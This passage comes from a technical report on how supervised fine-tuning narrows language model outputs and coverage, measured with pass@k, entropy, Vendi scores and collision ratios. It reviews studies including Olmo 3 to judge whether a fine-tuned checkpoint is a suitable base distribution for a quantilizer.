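where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k is too low on average. When n and k are both 16, the standard estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1, so a reliable average requires many problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses 256 samples per problem and recommends reporting the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 256, because success in one attempt and success in many can move in opposite directions.

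On any one problem, the model with the higher pass@1 also has the higher pass@k for every k, but *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that this order can reverse when scores are averaged over a benchmark. Suppose one model solves every problem 20% of the time, while another solves half of them 90% of the time and the rest 0.1% of the time. The second has the higher pass@1, 45% against 20%, but its pass@16 is lower, 51% against 97%. In that paper's experiments, reinforcement learning most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. On one task where the original model rarely succeeded, however, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

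If a quantilizer's utility score ranks correct actions first, its chance of returning one is min(1, g/q), where g is the base model's chance of sampling one. Pass@k with k = 1/q is always between 63% and 100% of that chance. A published pass@16 therefore roughly indicates how often a quantilizer with q = 1/16 could succeed with such a score and the same sampling settings. Pass@k with k larger than 1/q can greatly overstate the quantilizer's chance of success.

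If any harmless working repair counts as correct, pass@k also doesn't show that the redesign has become rarer. Under that scoring, fine-tuning raises pass@16 from 99.8% to nearly 100%, while the chance that a redesign appears in those 16 draws falls from 28% to 1.6%.

### Entropy, embedding distance and the Vendi score

Diversity measures are easy to apply because nobody has to judge which outputs are good, but for the same reason they can't distinguish a loss of good outputs from a loss of bad ones. Entropy, one such measure, is the average of log₂(1/p) over a model's outputs, where p is each output's probability. It is zero if the model always produces the same output.

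Pairwise embedding distance uses a second model to turn each output into a vector that reflects its meaning. The distance between two outputs is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the measure is the average distance over all pairs. The Vendi score puts the same cosines in a matrix and divides it by the number of outputs, K. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. It equals 1 if all K outputs are identical and K if their vectors are all at right angles, so researchers read it as the effective number of different outputs.

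The table applies these measures to the repair example, assuming that all wordings of a repair share one vector and that different repairs have vectors at right angles. The last column describes a pretrained model that never produces the redesign and gives the redesign's 2% to the patch.

| Measure | Pretrained model | SFT checkpoint | Pretrained model without the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, in bits | 1.02 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
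| Average pairwise distance | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Vendi score | 2.03 | 1.06 | 1.89 |
| Chance of a redesign in 16 draws | 28% | 1.6% | 0% |

Entropy falls by 0.94 bits after fine-tuning. Of this drop, 0.84 bits come from the change in how often the model produces a working repair, mostly because useless replies nearly vanish, and only 0.10 bits come from the shift from redesigns to patches. Entropy can also fall when coverage improves. A model that returned the patch 93% of the time, the redesign 6.2% and a useless reply 0.8% would have an entropy of 0.40 bits, well below the pretrained model's, but would produce the redesign three times as often.

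Pairwise distance is even less sensitive to rare actions, since an action with 2% probability appears in only about 4% of pairs. Completely removing the redesign lowers the average distance by only 0.01. The Vendi score in this example is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, so it is also insensitive to rare actions. Both measures also depend on the embedding model, which may place two programs close together if they differ in a single line, even if that line deletes data.

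Measures of wording can move in the opposite direction from measures of meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on reasoning examples made a model's output on a story-writing task more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. A length-corrected measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.73, while average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.24.

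### The Olmo 3 study

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of a pretrained model with its fine-tuned versions. They studied 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open language models whose developers released the checkpoint from each training stage. Each checkpoint has 7 billion parameters. The 15 tasks included summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about values. For each prompt, they drew 16 outputs at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, then measured diversity after removing any reasoning that preceded the final answer.

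The Think and Instruct lines of models both went through SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. SFT for the Think line used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint and continued SFT on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, drawn from a wider range of sources. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

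Averaged over the 15 tasks, the embedding distance between outputs was 62% lower for the Think SFT checkpoint than for the pretrained model, and 38% lower for the Instruct SFT checkpoint. After all three stages, both the Think and Instruct lines had lost about two thirds of the pretrained model's distance, while the RL-Zero models had lost only 7%. Most of the loss in the Think line therefore happened during SFT, the stage that produces the checkpoint an operator would want as a base.

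The loss of diversity did not predict the loss of correct answers well. The next table compares the two for the tasks with checkable answers. In HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes short programs. In CRUXEval it gives a program's output, and in IFEval it writes text that meets stated requirements. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a misconception.

| Task | Distance lost, Think SFT | Distance lost, Instruct SFT | Pass@16, pretrained | Pass@16, Think SFT | Pass@16, Instruct SFT |
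|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64% | 39% | 94.8% | 94–97% | 95.4% |
| MATH, algebra | 63% | 10% | 75.6% | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| MATH, geometry | 46% | 9% | 50.3% | 59.5% | 61.0% |
| HumanEval | 73% | 73% | 14.0% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| MBPP | 72% | 62% | 54.0% | 53.6% | 54.8% |
| CRUXEval | 60% | 9% | 61.0% | 74.5% | 73.6% |
| IFEval | 45% | 51% | 74.1% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 66% | 8% | 28.5% | 21.5% | 24.0% |

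On GSM8K, pass@16 hardly changed, although the Think SFT checkpoint had lost almost two thirds of its diversity. Fine-tuning mainly raised the share of correct outputs, from 52% to 92%. On HumanEval, both SFT checkpoints lost 73% of their diversity but gained more than 80 points in pass@16. Only TruthfulQA showed a clear loss of correct answers. The pretrained model and both SFT checkpoints answered about 10% of its questions correctly on the first attempt, but the fine-tuned models gained less from the other 15 attempts. Most tasks had about 500 problems, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

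To separate removed errors from lost variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance over all outputs and again over correct outputs only. On GSM8K, the distance in the Think SFT checkpoint fell from 0.172 to 0.061 over all outputs and from 0.135 to 0.060 over correct ones. By their estimate, narrowing among correct outputs makes up 83% of the lost diversity on IFEval, 57–64% on the math tasks, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval, and removing errors accounts for the rest.

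These shares are rough. The distances for the SFT checkpoints alone imply higher shares on MBPP, 66% for Think and 54% for Instruct. The correct-only measure can also be computed only for problems with at least two correct outputs, so it covers different problems for a model that often fails than for one that usually succeeds. On HumanEval, the pretrained model solved so few problems that its figure is based on a small and probably easy subset.

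Comparing programs' syntax trees gives more direct evidence of narrowing. Two programs have a distance of 0 if their trees contain the same pieces and 1 if they share none. Among correct MBPP programs, the average distance fell from 0.93 in the pretrained model to 0.68 in the Instruct SFT checkpoint and 0.53 in the Think SFT checkpoint. The fine-tuned models solved about as many problems in 16 attempts as the pretrained model, but their programs were more alike. This narrowing does no harm if every correct program is equally good. If some are better designed than others, as in the repair example, the best ones may have become rarer, and neither pass@16 nor the syntax measure would detect this.

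Several features of the study limit what an operator can take from it:

- The models have 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may narrow more or less.
- Sixteen samples per prompt reveal common outputs but not rare ones.
- Top-p sampling at 0.95 can remove rare actions altogether. In the repair example it could exclude the redesign under both models, and the measured loss would then be zero.
- The Instruct line began from the Think SFT checkpoint, so the 38% loss is not the effect of its data on a pretrained model. It is what remained after further training had restored some of the earlier loss.
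- Some training data overlapped with the test material for HumanEval, CRUXEval, IFEval and MATH, which may have raised pass@16 after fine-tuning.

The low temperature alone does not explain the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues found that the pretrained model's embedding distance was only 11% lower at these settings than at its recommended settings. They did not repeat this comparison on the fine-tuned models.

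### Quality control and merged answers

A fall in diversity may be an improvement. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue that most of the apparent loss comes from two changes that users would welcome. Fine-tuned models stop giving irrelevant and unhelpful responses, and they give one longer answer covering points that a pretrained model would spread over several responses.

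One study compared the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with its conversational version, Llama 2 Chat, drawing five responses to each of 434 questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums. On the controversial questions, average vocabulary overlap between responses to the same question rose from 0.17 for the pretrained model to 0.36 for the chat model, which looks like a loss of diversity. The average response also grew from 37 words to 412. The pretrained model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides.

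Lake and colleagues tested whether the chat model had lost useful information. They used GPT-4 to rate the helpfulness of each response from the pretrained model, and how much of that response's content a response from the chat model covered. Helpful responses tended to be covered, and responses with content that the chat model left out tended to be unhelpful. The researchers conclude that the chat model had lost little high-quality information.

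Their finding is good evidence that a fall in diversity does not by itself show a loss of good actions, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning preserves them. With five samples per question, a useful response with a probability of 2% appears in only about one set in ten, so the comparison mostly tests common responses. The chat model was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback after SFT, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of SFT, which is the stage that matters here. Lake and colleagues wanted questions with several valid answers, so their 50 forum questions exclude most coding and rewriting tasks.

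Merging also works better for information than for actions, because it makes up for lost variety only when one action can deliver the benefits of several. One answer can give a reader the case for and against a policy. But a repair agent has to change the program in one way, so it cannot apply both the patch and the redesign. If it applies the patch and mentions that a redesign is possible, the response is only as valuable as the patch.

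The Olmo 3 results partly support the quality-control explanation. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that the removal of errors accounts for nearly all of the lost diversity on HumanEval but only about a sixth on IFEval, where most of the loss is among outputs that already met the requirements. They conclude that the quality-control view and the view that diversity loss is harmful are each partly right, to a degree that depends on the task.

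### Pass@k during fine-tuning

Comparing one pretrained model with one finished checkpoint can miss a loss that develops during training. Dang and colleagues measured pass@k repeatedly while fine-tuning two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on 30,000 rephrased math problems for up to ten passes through the data. They estimated success rates from 100 solutions per test problem. Pass@1 rose throughout, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell.

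Solutions also became less varied over the same period. On GSM8K, later Gemma checkpoints gave fewer distinct answers and fewer distinct sequences of operations, and the embeddings of their solutions became more alike. The models increasingly repeated one solution per problem, whether or not it was correct, so their success rates on individual problems moved towards 0 or 1.

Dang and colleagues express the effect as a limit on average pass@k:

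average pass@k ≤ 1 − (b² + v)^(k/2),

where b is the average error rate and v is the variance of the success rate across problems. If b stays the same, a larger variance lowers the limit. The limit can be far from the truth, however. For the earlier model that solved half of its problems 90% of the time and the rest 0.1% of the time, it is 99.6% at k = 16, while the true value is 51%. An operator who has success rates for individual problems should compute pass@k from them directly.

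The measured decline was modest in some cases. With temperature tuned for each comparison, pass@8 fell from 76.0% at the best Qwen checkpoint to 73.7% at the last. Repetition lowered pass@8 much more, since it would have been 87.8% if the last checkpoint's eight guesses had been its eight most probable distinct answers. Many correct answers were still among the model's more probable ones, but it sampled the same wrong answer repeatedly instead.

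A larger model showed a weaker effect. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 114,000 reasoning examples and tested it on 30 competition problems. Its answers became less varied and its gains in pass@16 and pass@32 slowed, but neither measure fell. The decline in the small models is relative to an early SFT checkpoint, so it shows that longer fine-tuning can reduce coverage, but not that the final checkpoint has worse coverage than the pretrained model.

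Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found the same rise and fall in two other fine-tuning runs on models of about half a billion and one billion parameters. They then made the later checkpoints begin each solution with one of their eight most probable opening tokens, chosen uniformly at random. This substantially raised pass@k for larger k, without further training. So at least some of the missing solutions had become improbable only at the first step, and the model could still complete them once it had started them.

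Malladi and colleagues compare fine-tuned models with the pretrained model, measuring losses and gains separately. They select problems that the pretrained model can solve some of the time, with a pass@16 between 5% and 95%. For each one, they estimate pass@16 before and after SFT from the success rate in one attempt. The coverage ratio is the sum of all decreases divided by the sum of all increases. A ratio above 1 means that fine-tuning lost more coverage on these problems than it gained.

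The coverage-ratio study fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base on four sets of math or programming examples, which gave 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. The ratio was above 1 in 11 of them. This seems to conflict with the Olmo 3 study, in which pass@16 mostly stayed level or rose, but the coverage ratio leaves out problems that the pretrained model almost never solved, where fine-tuning has the most to gain. The training data also differed, since the coverage-ratio study used narrow sets of examples, while the Olmo 3 checkpoints were trained on millions of varied ones.

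### Lost variety and lost coverage

The Instruct SFT checkpoint lost 73% of its diversity on HumanEval but solved many more problems in 16 attempts. On TruthfulQA, it lost 8% and solved fewer. We can't tell from a diversity score whether coverage rose or fell, because that depends on which outputs disappeared and what replaced them.

If the lost outputs were useless or harmful, coverage is unchanged or better. If they were other wordings of a good action, or different actions of equal value, a quantilizer with an accurate utility score loses nothing. With an inaccurate score, it loses a safeguard, because no other good action can replace the one that remains if the score wrongly ranks it low. If the lost outputs were better than those that remain, coverage of the best actions has fallen, even if pass@k has risen.

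How much a loss matters also depends on q. If the good actions rank first and fine-tuning cuts their total probability from 60% to 20%, they still fill the whole top tenth, and a 0.1-quantilizer returns a good action every time. The redesign's 2% under the pretrained model was already too little to fill the top tenth, so any loss made the quantilizer less likely to return it.

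## Finding out why a fine-tuned model has narrowed

The redesign's probability could have fallen from 2% to 0.1% for several reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. If training went on too long, an earlier checkpoint may be a better base. If the chat format suppresses the redesign, the operator can change the prompt. But if the people who wrote the demonstrations hardly ever redesigned anything, the model may be imitating them accurately, and more training on their work won't help.

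### One demonstration per prompt

SFT minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token of a demonstration. On a single demonstration, the loss reaches zero only when the model gives that response a probability of 1. *SED-SFT* (2026) describes this as a strong push towards the one path shown. This is harmless where only one continuation is right, but it removes alternatives where the reasoning could have branched.

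Each training step raises the score of the demonstrated token in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability. As an example, we can treat the four repairs as four tokens and train the pretrained model repeatedly on the patch with a step size of 1. After one step, the patch has a probability of 62%, the useless reply 36% and the redesign still 2.0%. After five steps, they have 90%, 9% and 1.1%. Training takes probability mainly from useless replies at first, and later from redesigns too. With enough steps, the probability of everything except the patch approaches zero. In a real network, each step also changes the responses to other prompts, so these numbers only illustrate the order in which replies lose probability.

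A typical dataset has one demonstration per prompt but many similar prompts. If the demonstrators redesign 6% of programs and patch the rest, and nothing in a program reveals which ones they redesign, the model's average loss on new programs is lowest, at 0.23, when it also redesigns 6% of them. The model can get below 0.23 on the training examples only by memorizing which program received which repair. If it then assigns 99.9% probability to patching and 0.1% to redesigning on new programs, its loss on new demonstrations is 0.42. An operator can therefore recognize memorization when the loss rises on held-out demonstrations but keeps falling on the training set.

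*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) tested what happens when training data include only one of several equally good responses. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants, using a search program to find the best moves. One dataset gave a single best move for each position, while another gave all the best moves, with the same positions and number of examples. The researchers then sampled eight moves from each model in each of 200 positions per game, half of which were not in the training data.

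Training on single moves raised accuracy and sharply reduced variety. Models that also learned to reason before moving almost always repeated one move. Training on all the best moves preserved more variety, but models that answered without reasoning were often less accurate than after single-move training.

Some loss of variety is unavoidable when a model stops playing bad moves. Sha and colleagues separate this part by computing the highest entropy that a given accuracy allows. If k of the n legal moves are best and the model plays a best move with probability p, the ceiling is

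h(p) + p·log₂k + (1 − p)·log₂(n − k),

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability p. With seven legal moves, three of them best, and 90% accuracy, the ceiling is 2.1 bits, against 2.8 bits for random play. A model that gives 90% to one best move and 10% to one bad move has only 0.47 bits. Accuracy accounts for 0.7 bits of its narrowing, and the other 1.6 are excess. Most of the trained models fell well below the ceiling.

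But not all of the excess is error. In the single-move data, the demonstrator always plays the first best move on the search program's list, so a perfect copy would have no variety either. The stronger evidence of a training error is that variety fell within the first few passes through the data, often long before accuracy was high. The models were therefore becoming confident in moves that no demonstration recommended.

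### Ignored patterns and forgotten ones

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) attribute narrowing to two processes, which they call ignorance and forgetting. Ignorance is a failure to learn patterns that are rare in the demonstrations, and forgetting is the loss of variety acquired in pretraining.

They fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, and measured on a scale from 0 to 100 how much the wording of responses to the same prompt overlapped. Overlap rose in 11 of 12 comparisons with the starting models. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on stories. Its developers had already trained it to reason step by step, and attempts at this kept appearing in its stories. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model that had received only pretraining, overlap rose from 11 to 23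 on short stories and from 13 to 45 on short instructions. Another language model rated the responses' quality out of 5, and the Mistral model's average rating rose from 3.9 to 4.8 on stories and from 3.8 to 4.2 on instructions.

The evidence for the two causes is indirect. Klypa and Cherednichenko repeated the fine-tuning with each of two other losses. The first gives more weight to poorly predicted tokens and is meant to counter ignorance. The second was designed by earlier researchers to counter forgetting. Both losses reduced the overlap compared with ordinary SFT. But Klypa and Cherednichenko also prove that the second loss is equivalent to cross-entropy at a different temperature, which keeps the model from becoming too confident about any token. The second loss could therefore increase variety even if forgetting were not the problem.

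A more direct test is to compare how often redesigns appear in the demonstrations for similar tasks with how often the model produces them. If 6% of the demonstrations are redesigns and the SFT checkpoint produces them 0.1% of the time, the model has failed to reproduce a pattern in its data. If the demonstrations contain no redesigns and the pretrained model produced them 2% of the time, the model has forgotten a behavior it had before fine-tuning. An operator without access to the training data has to ask the developer for the counts.

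### Too many passes through the data

Even good demonstrations can narrow a model if training repeats them too often. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on 500 others. The model had to answer without showing any reasoning.

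| Passes through the data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

With every pass, success in one attempt rose and success in 256 or more attempts fell. An operator who chose a checkpoint by its pass@1 would pick the one with the worst coverage.

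The researchers trace the decline to overconfidence. They recorded the probability the model gave its most likely answer, which they approximated by taking the most probable token at every step. This probability grew throughout training, but only a small share of the very confident answers were right. When the model is very confident in a wrong answer, drawing more samples mostly repeats it.

Easy problems contributed most to the decline. At two points in the first pass, Chen, Raventós and colleagues calculated how a small training step on unseen problems of each difficulty level would affect success in 256 attempts. Early on, problems of every level improved the success rate, but near the end the easiest problems lowered it.

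The effect was much milder when the demonstrations included worked solutions. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one pass to 61.7% after three, then fell slightly to 60.9% after five. The large losses in the table may also overstate the damage to useful actions. Many MATH answers are short numbers, so a model that guesses thousands of times will sometimes be right by luck, and a more confident model loses those lucky answers too. A repair agent that writes whole programs gains little from lucky guesses.

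To test for overtraining, an operator needs to compare several checkpoints from the same run. If the good actions become more common and then rarer while pass@1 keeps rising, training length is a likely cause. The small models that Dang and colleagues fine-tuned showed this pattern. If the good actions are already rare after the first pass through the training data, the cause probably lies elsewhere.

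### Chat templates and reasoning

The prompt format can narrow a model's output without any further change to its weights. Instruction-tuned models usually receive their prompts in a chat template, which adds markers to show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An et al., 2025) compared the outputs of five instruction-tuned models given the same instructions with and without their templates. On nine tasks, including answering questions, finishing stories and recommending books, output was more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one of the models, the SFT checkpoint Tulu-3-8B-SFT, removing the template raised the average embedding distance between its endings to one set of stories from 0.39 to 0.56.

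Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones restored only a little variety, as did replacing them with plain-text labels for the user and the assistant. Yun and colleagues also found that token entropy over the first 50 tokens of responses to 128 instructions was lower with the template. They suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model to associate the dialogue format with a narrow style of response.

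The extra variety was not always useful. When they tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model without the chat template it was fine-tuned with, its score fell from 39% to 24% on GSM8K but rose from 16% to 30% on HumanEval. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general questions, they drew up to 32 responses per question and used a reward model to choose the best. Responses generated with the template did better at every number of samples. This comparison matters more to an operator than the diversity scores, because choosing the best of many responses is close to what a quantilizer does.

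A second copy of the model, fine-tuned without any template, did better still on AlpacaEval, and its output was more varied than the template model's on eight of the nine tasks. The training format may therefore cause some of the loss, and removing the template afterwards is an imperfect substitute for training without it.

An operator can test whether the template contributes to the narrowing by sampling from the same SFT checkpoint with and without the template and counting the good actions in each sample. If redesigns reappear without the template, the model can still produce them. But removing the template also changes the base distribution, and the new one may have higher average harm.

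Step-by-step reasoning can have a similar effect. In the board games, models gave less varied moves with reasoning than without it in 21 of 24 comparisons, including comparisons of the original model, and accuracy often didn't improve. Sha and colleagues suggest that a model begins with a weak preference for one move, which its reasoning then strengthens. Karouzos and colleagues found no such effect in the Olmo 3 Think models. When they suppressed the reasoning, accuracy fell on every checkable task they report, but the answers remained about as similar as before, so the narrowing was already in the weights. Suppressing the reasoning and comparing the answers takes little enough compute that an operator can do it for each candidate base.

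### Small losses over many choices

As in the earlier example of the five-decision plan, small losses multiply over the steps of an action. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of each of ten needed choices from 10% to 5%, the whole plan becomes 1,024 times less likely. Milder drops can also make a plan rare when the pretrained model produces it fairly often. If the probability of each of ten choices falls from 80% to 60%, the plan's probability falls from 10.7% to 0.6%.

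A change of this size can be hard to see in average token loss. Reducing the plan's probability by a factor of 1,024 adds 6.9 to its total loss, or 0.014 per token over 500 tokens.

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that diversity loss can compound across token positions. They measure diversity as the effective number of valid responses (the exponential of their entropy) divided by the total number of valid responses. They assume that valid tokens rank above invalid ones at each step and that token probabilities fall by a constant factor from one rank to the next. Under these assumptions, if the temperature is low enough for nearly all output to be valid, diversity is at most about 1/2^m, where m is the number of positions with more than one valid token. With ten such positions, the model effectively uses at most about a thousandth of the valid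 responses.

In one test, Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for random sequences of two, three or four digits and computed the exact probability of every sequence. When they set the temperature low enough to keep the output valid, the model lost more diversity on longer sequences. These results show how concentration at each token compounds over a sequence, but not that SFT causes the concentration. The researchers leave open how much pretraining, instruction tuning and later stages each contribute.

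An operator can find where the loss occurs by sampling redesigns from the pretrained model and comparing their token probabilities under the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Small drops at many tokens indicate that losses compound across the sequence, while a large drop at one token indicates that the fine-tuned model seldom chooses that token and so seldom produces the redesigns that follow from it. Nguyen and colleagues saw the second pattern in experiments where varying the first token recovered many missing solutions. Both patterns can occur together.

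### Comparing the model with its demonstrators

All of these comparisons start from the pretrained model, but the demonstrations may be uniform. In the Olmo 3 study, for example, the larger loss occurred in the SFT checkpoint trained on examples from only two models. An operator has to compare the model with the demonstrators to find out whether SFT has narrowed it more than its data justify.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, make this comparison with collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. For a distribution p, it is

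C(p) = Σ p(a)²,

summed over all responses a. Four equally likely responses have a collision probability of 1/4, so 1/C(p) serves as the effective number of responses. The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the demonstrators'. A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than they do, and a ratio below 1 means that it is more varied.

To explain how R departs from 1, they imagine repeating the fine-tuning many times with fresh samples of demonstrations. Let b(a) be the model's average probability for response a over these runs, minus the demonstrators' probability p(a). The average ratio is then

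1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment)/C(p).

- Variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ between runs, added up over all responses.
- Squared bias is Σ b(a)².
- Alignment is 2Σ p(a)b(a).

Variance and squared bias are never negative, so they can only increase repetition. Alignment is negative when the model, on average, gives too little probability to the demonstrators' common responses, and it can then outweigh the other two.

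In one example, demonstrators patch 94% of programs and redesign 6%, which gives a collision probability of 0.887. If each run sees one demonstration and copies it with certainty, 94% of the resulting models always patch and 6% always redesign. The models' average matches the demonstrators' distribution, so squared bias and alignment are zero. Yet every model has narrowed to one response, entirely because of variance, and R is 1.13. If every run instead produces a model that patches 70% of the time and redesigns 30%, variance is zero, squared bias is 0.115, alignment is −0.422 and R is 0.65.

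Skobelev and colleagues measured all three terms on artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. For each of two languages, they trained 100 small transformers at each of 100 sample sizes. Models that started from random weights were too varied at the smallest sample sizes and too repetitive at most others. Models that started with their probability concentrated on a few common tokens were already too repetitive at the smallest sample size, mainly because of variance. Too little data can therefore make a model either too varied or too repetitive.

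They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the demonstrators to the model:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q),

where q is the model's distribution. The proof considers pairs of independent responses. A collision is an event for such a pair, so the gap cannot exceed the total variation between the distributions of pairs from p and from q. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, and the divergence for a pair is twice that for a single response. The same bound holds if a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces exact identity.

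For a single choice, a divergence of 0.01 keeps the gap below 0.1. But the bound becomes useless for long responses, as does the KL limit on the coverage profile. The paper states that this limitation applies to its own programming experiment.

### Surveys and programs

The main experiments used four instruction-tuned models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. For the surveys, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned them on answers to the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person's demographic group, asked a question and listed the possible answers, so the researchers could compute the model's exact probability for each answer and compare it with how often real people in that group chose it.

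Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which means their answers had roughly a third to two thirds of the variety of human answers. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, already had a ratio close to 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. With less data, however, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose at first, reaching 2.2 on the General Social Survey.

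After fine-tuning, the models were closer to humans in which answers they favoured, as well as in how varied their answers were. The median total variation between model and human answers fell from 0.32 to 0.76 before fine-tuning, depending on the model and survey, to between 0.06 and 0.11 after training on all the data. Median ratios were also near 1, at 1.01 to 1.05, when the models were compared only with people whose answers were not in the training data.

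For programs, the researchers used CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming-contest problems. They compared the programs' syntax trees for similarity because two complete programs are almost never identical. The next table gives the median ratios on problems for which each model produced at least two readable programs both before and after fine-tuning.

| Problems compared | Ratio before fine-tuning | Ratio after fine-tuning |
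|---|---|---|
| 2,646 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| 2,569 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 986 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 2,646 | 1.64 | 0.97 |

Each row shows one model. All four ratios moved closer to 1 after fine-tuning, two of them from below. The measure counts only programs that Python can parse. In the third row, only 13.5% of the model's programs parsed before fine-tuning, compared with 89.7% afterwards, so its earlier ratio describes a small and possibly unusual part of its output. The models also ran with different default settings, which makes comparisons between them unreliable.

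These results refute the idea that cross-entropy always narrows a model. They don't contradict the coverage loss found in other studies, because the training data were very different. The surveys had many people's answers to each question and CodeNet had many accepted programs for most problems, whereas a typical instruction dataset has one response per prompt, often from a single model. The four models had also been instruction-tuned beforehand, so the experiments show that SFT on varied human data can correct a narrowed model, but not what the same data would do to a model that has only been pretrained.

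A collision ratio near 1 is also weak evidence about rare actions, because squaring makes small probabilities contribute almost nothing to it. The SFT checkpoint in the repair example produces redesigns 60 times less often than demonstrators who redesign 6% of programs, yet its ratio relative to them is 1.10, which would count as a near match in the surveys. A small KL divergence can hide the same kind of loss, as the comparison with the coverage profile showed.

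### Training errors and faithful copies

Comparing the SFT checkpoint's output with demonstrations it was not trained on, preferably several from different people for each prompt, shows whether the narrowing comes from training or from the demonstrators. If these demonstrations contain redesigns 6% of the time and the model produces them 0.1% of the time, the narrowing is a training error. More demonstrations of the same kind, or fewer passes through the existing ones, may correct it. If redesigns are about as rare in the held-out demonstrations as in the model's output, the model has copied its demonstrators accurately, and better training on the same data would not fix the shortage.

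When the demonstrators never redesign, more data makes the coverage loss worse. Relative to people who always patch, the pretrained model has a collision ratio of 0.55, so by this measure it is too varied. Fine-tuning can bring the ratio to exactly 1 only by removing the redesign and every other response except the patch. The same conflict arises in the board games, where a model that copied the single-move data perfectly would never play the other, equally good moves. In such cases the redesign survives only because training is incomplete, and an early checkpoint gives it more probability than a late one.

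Incomplete training preserves the destructive shortcut for the same reason. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model assigns to the responses in the data, so it does not distinguish a harmful action that careful demonstrators avoid from a good one they never thought of. A model that perfectly imitated demonstrators who only ever patch would take neither action.

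## Checking whether the model's likelihoods can be trusted

Narrowing changes a model's probabilities as well as its outputs, and some uses of a base distribution depend on those probabilities. A language model can compute the probability, or likelihood, of any response without generating it. Researchers often report that fine-tuned models are poorly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities don't match the reference they should match. Whether this affects a quantilizer depends on which reference is used and whether the quantilizer uses likelihoods at all.

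### Three meanings of calibration

Researchers use the word for three different properties:

- A model has confidence calibration if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often they are correct. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right.
- It has sampling fidelity if its samples follow a distribution that the prompt specifies. When a prompt asks for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, repeated calls return them in those proportions.
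- It has human fidelity if it takes each action as often as the trusted people it stands in for.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) studies sampling fidelity and explicitly sets confidence calibration aside. Neither property implies human fidelity. The SFT checkpoint in the repair example gives the patch a probability of 99%. If the patch works on 99% of programs, the checkpoint's confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it still redesigns programs one-sixtieth as often as people who redesign 6% of them. Human fidelity doesn't imply confidence calibration either, because a perfect copy of people who share a misconception gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

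### Where a quantilizer uses likelihoods

Plain sampling does not require likelihoods, because the quantilizer only has to rank the actions it draws. The 1/q bound holds relative to whatever distribution produced the draws, so even a badly overconfident model is a valid base if the operator has estimated harm from the model's samples.

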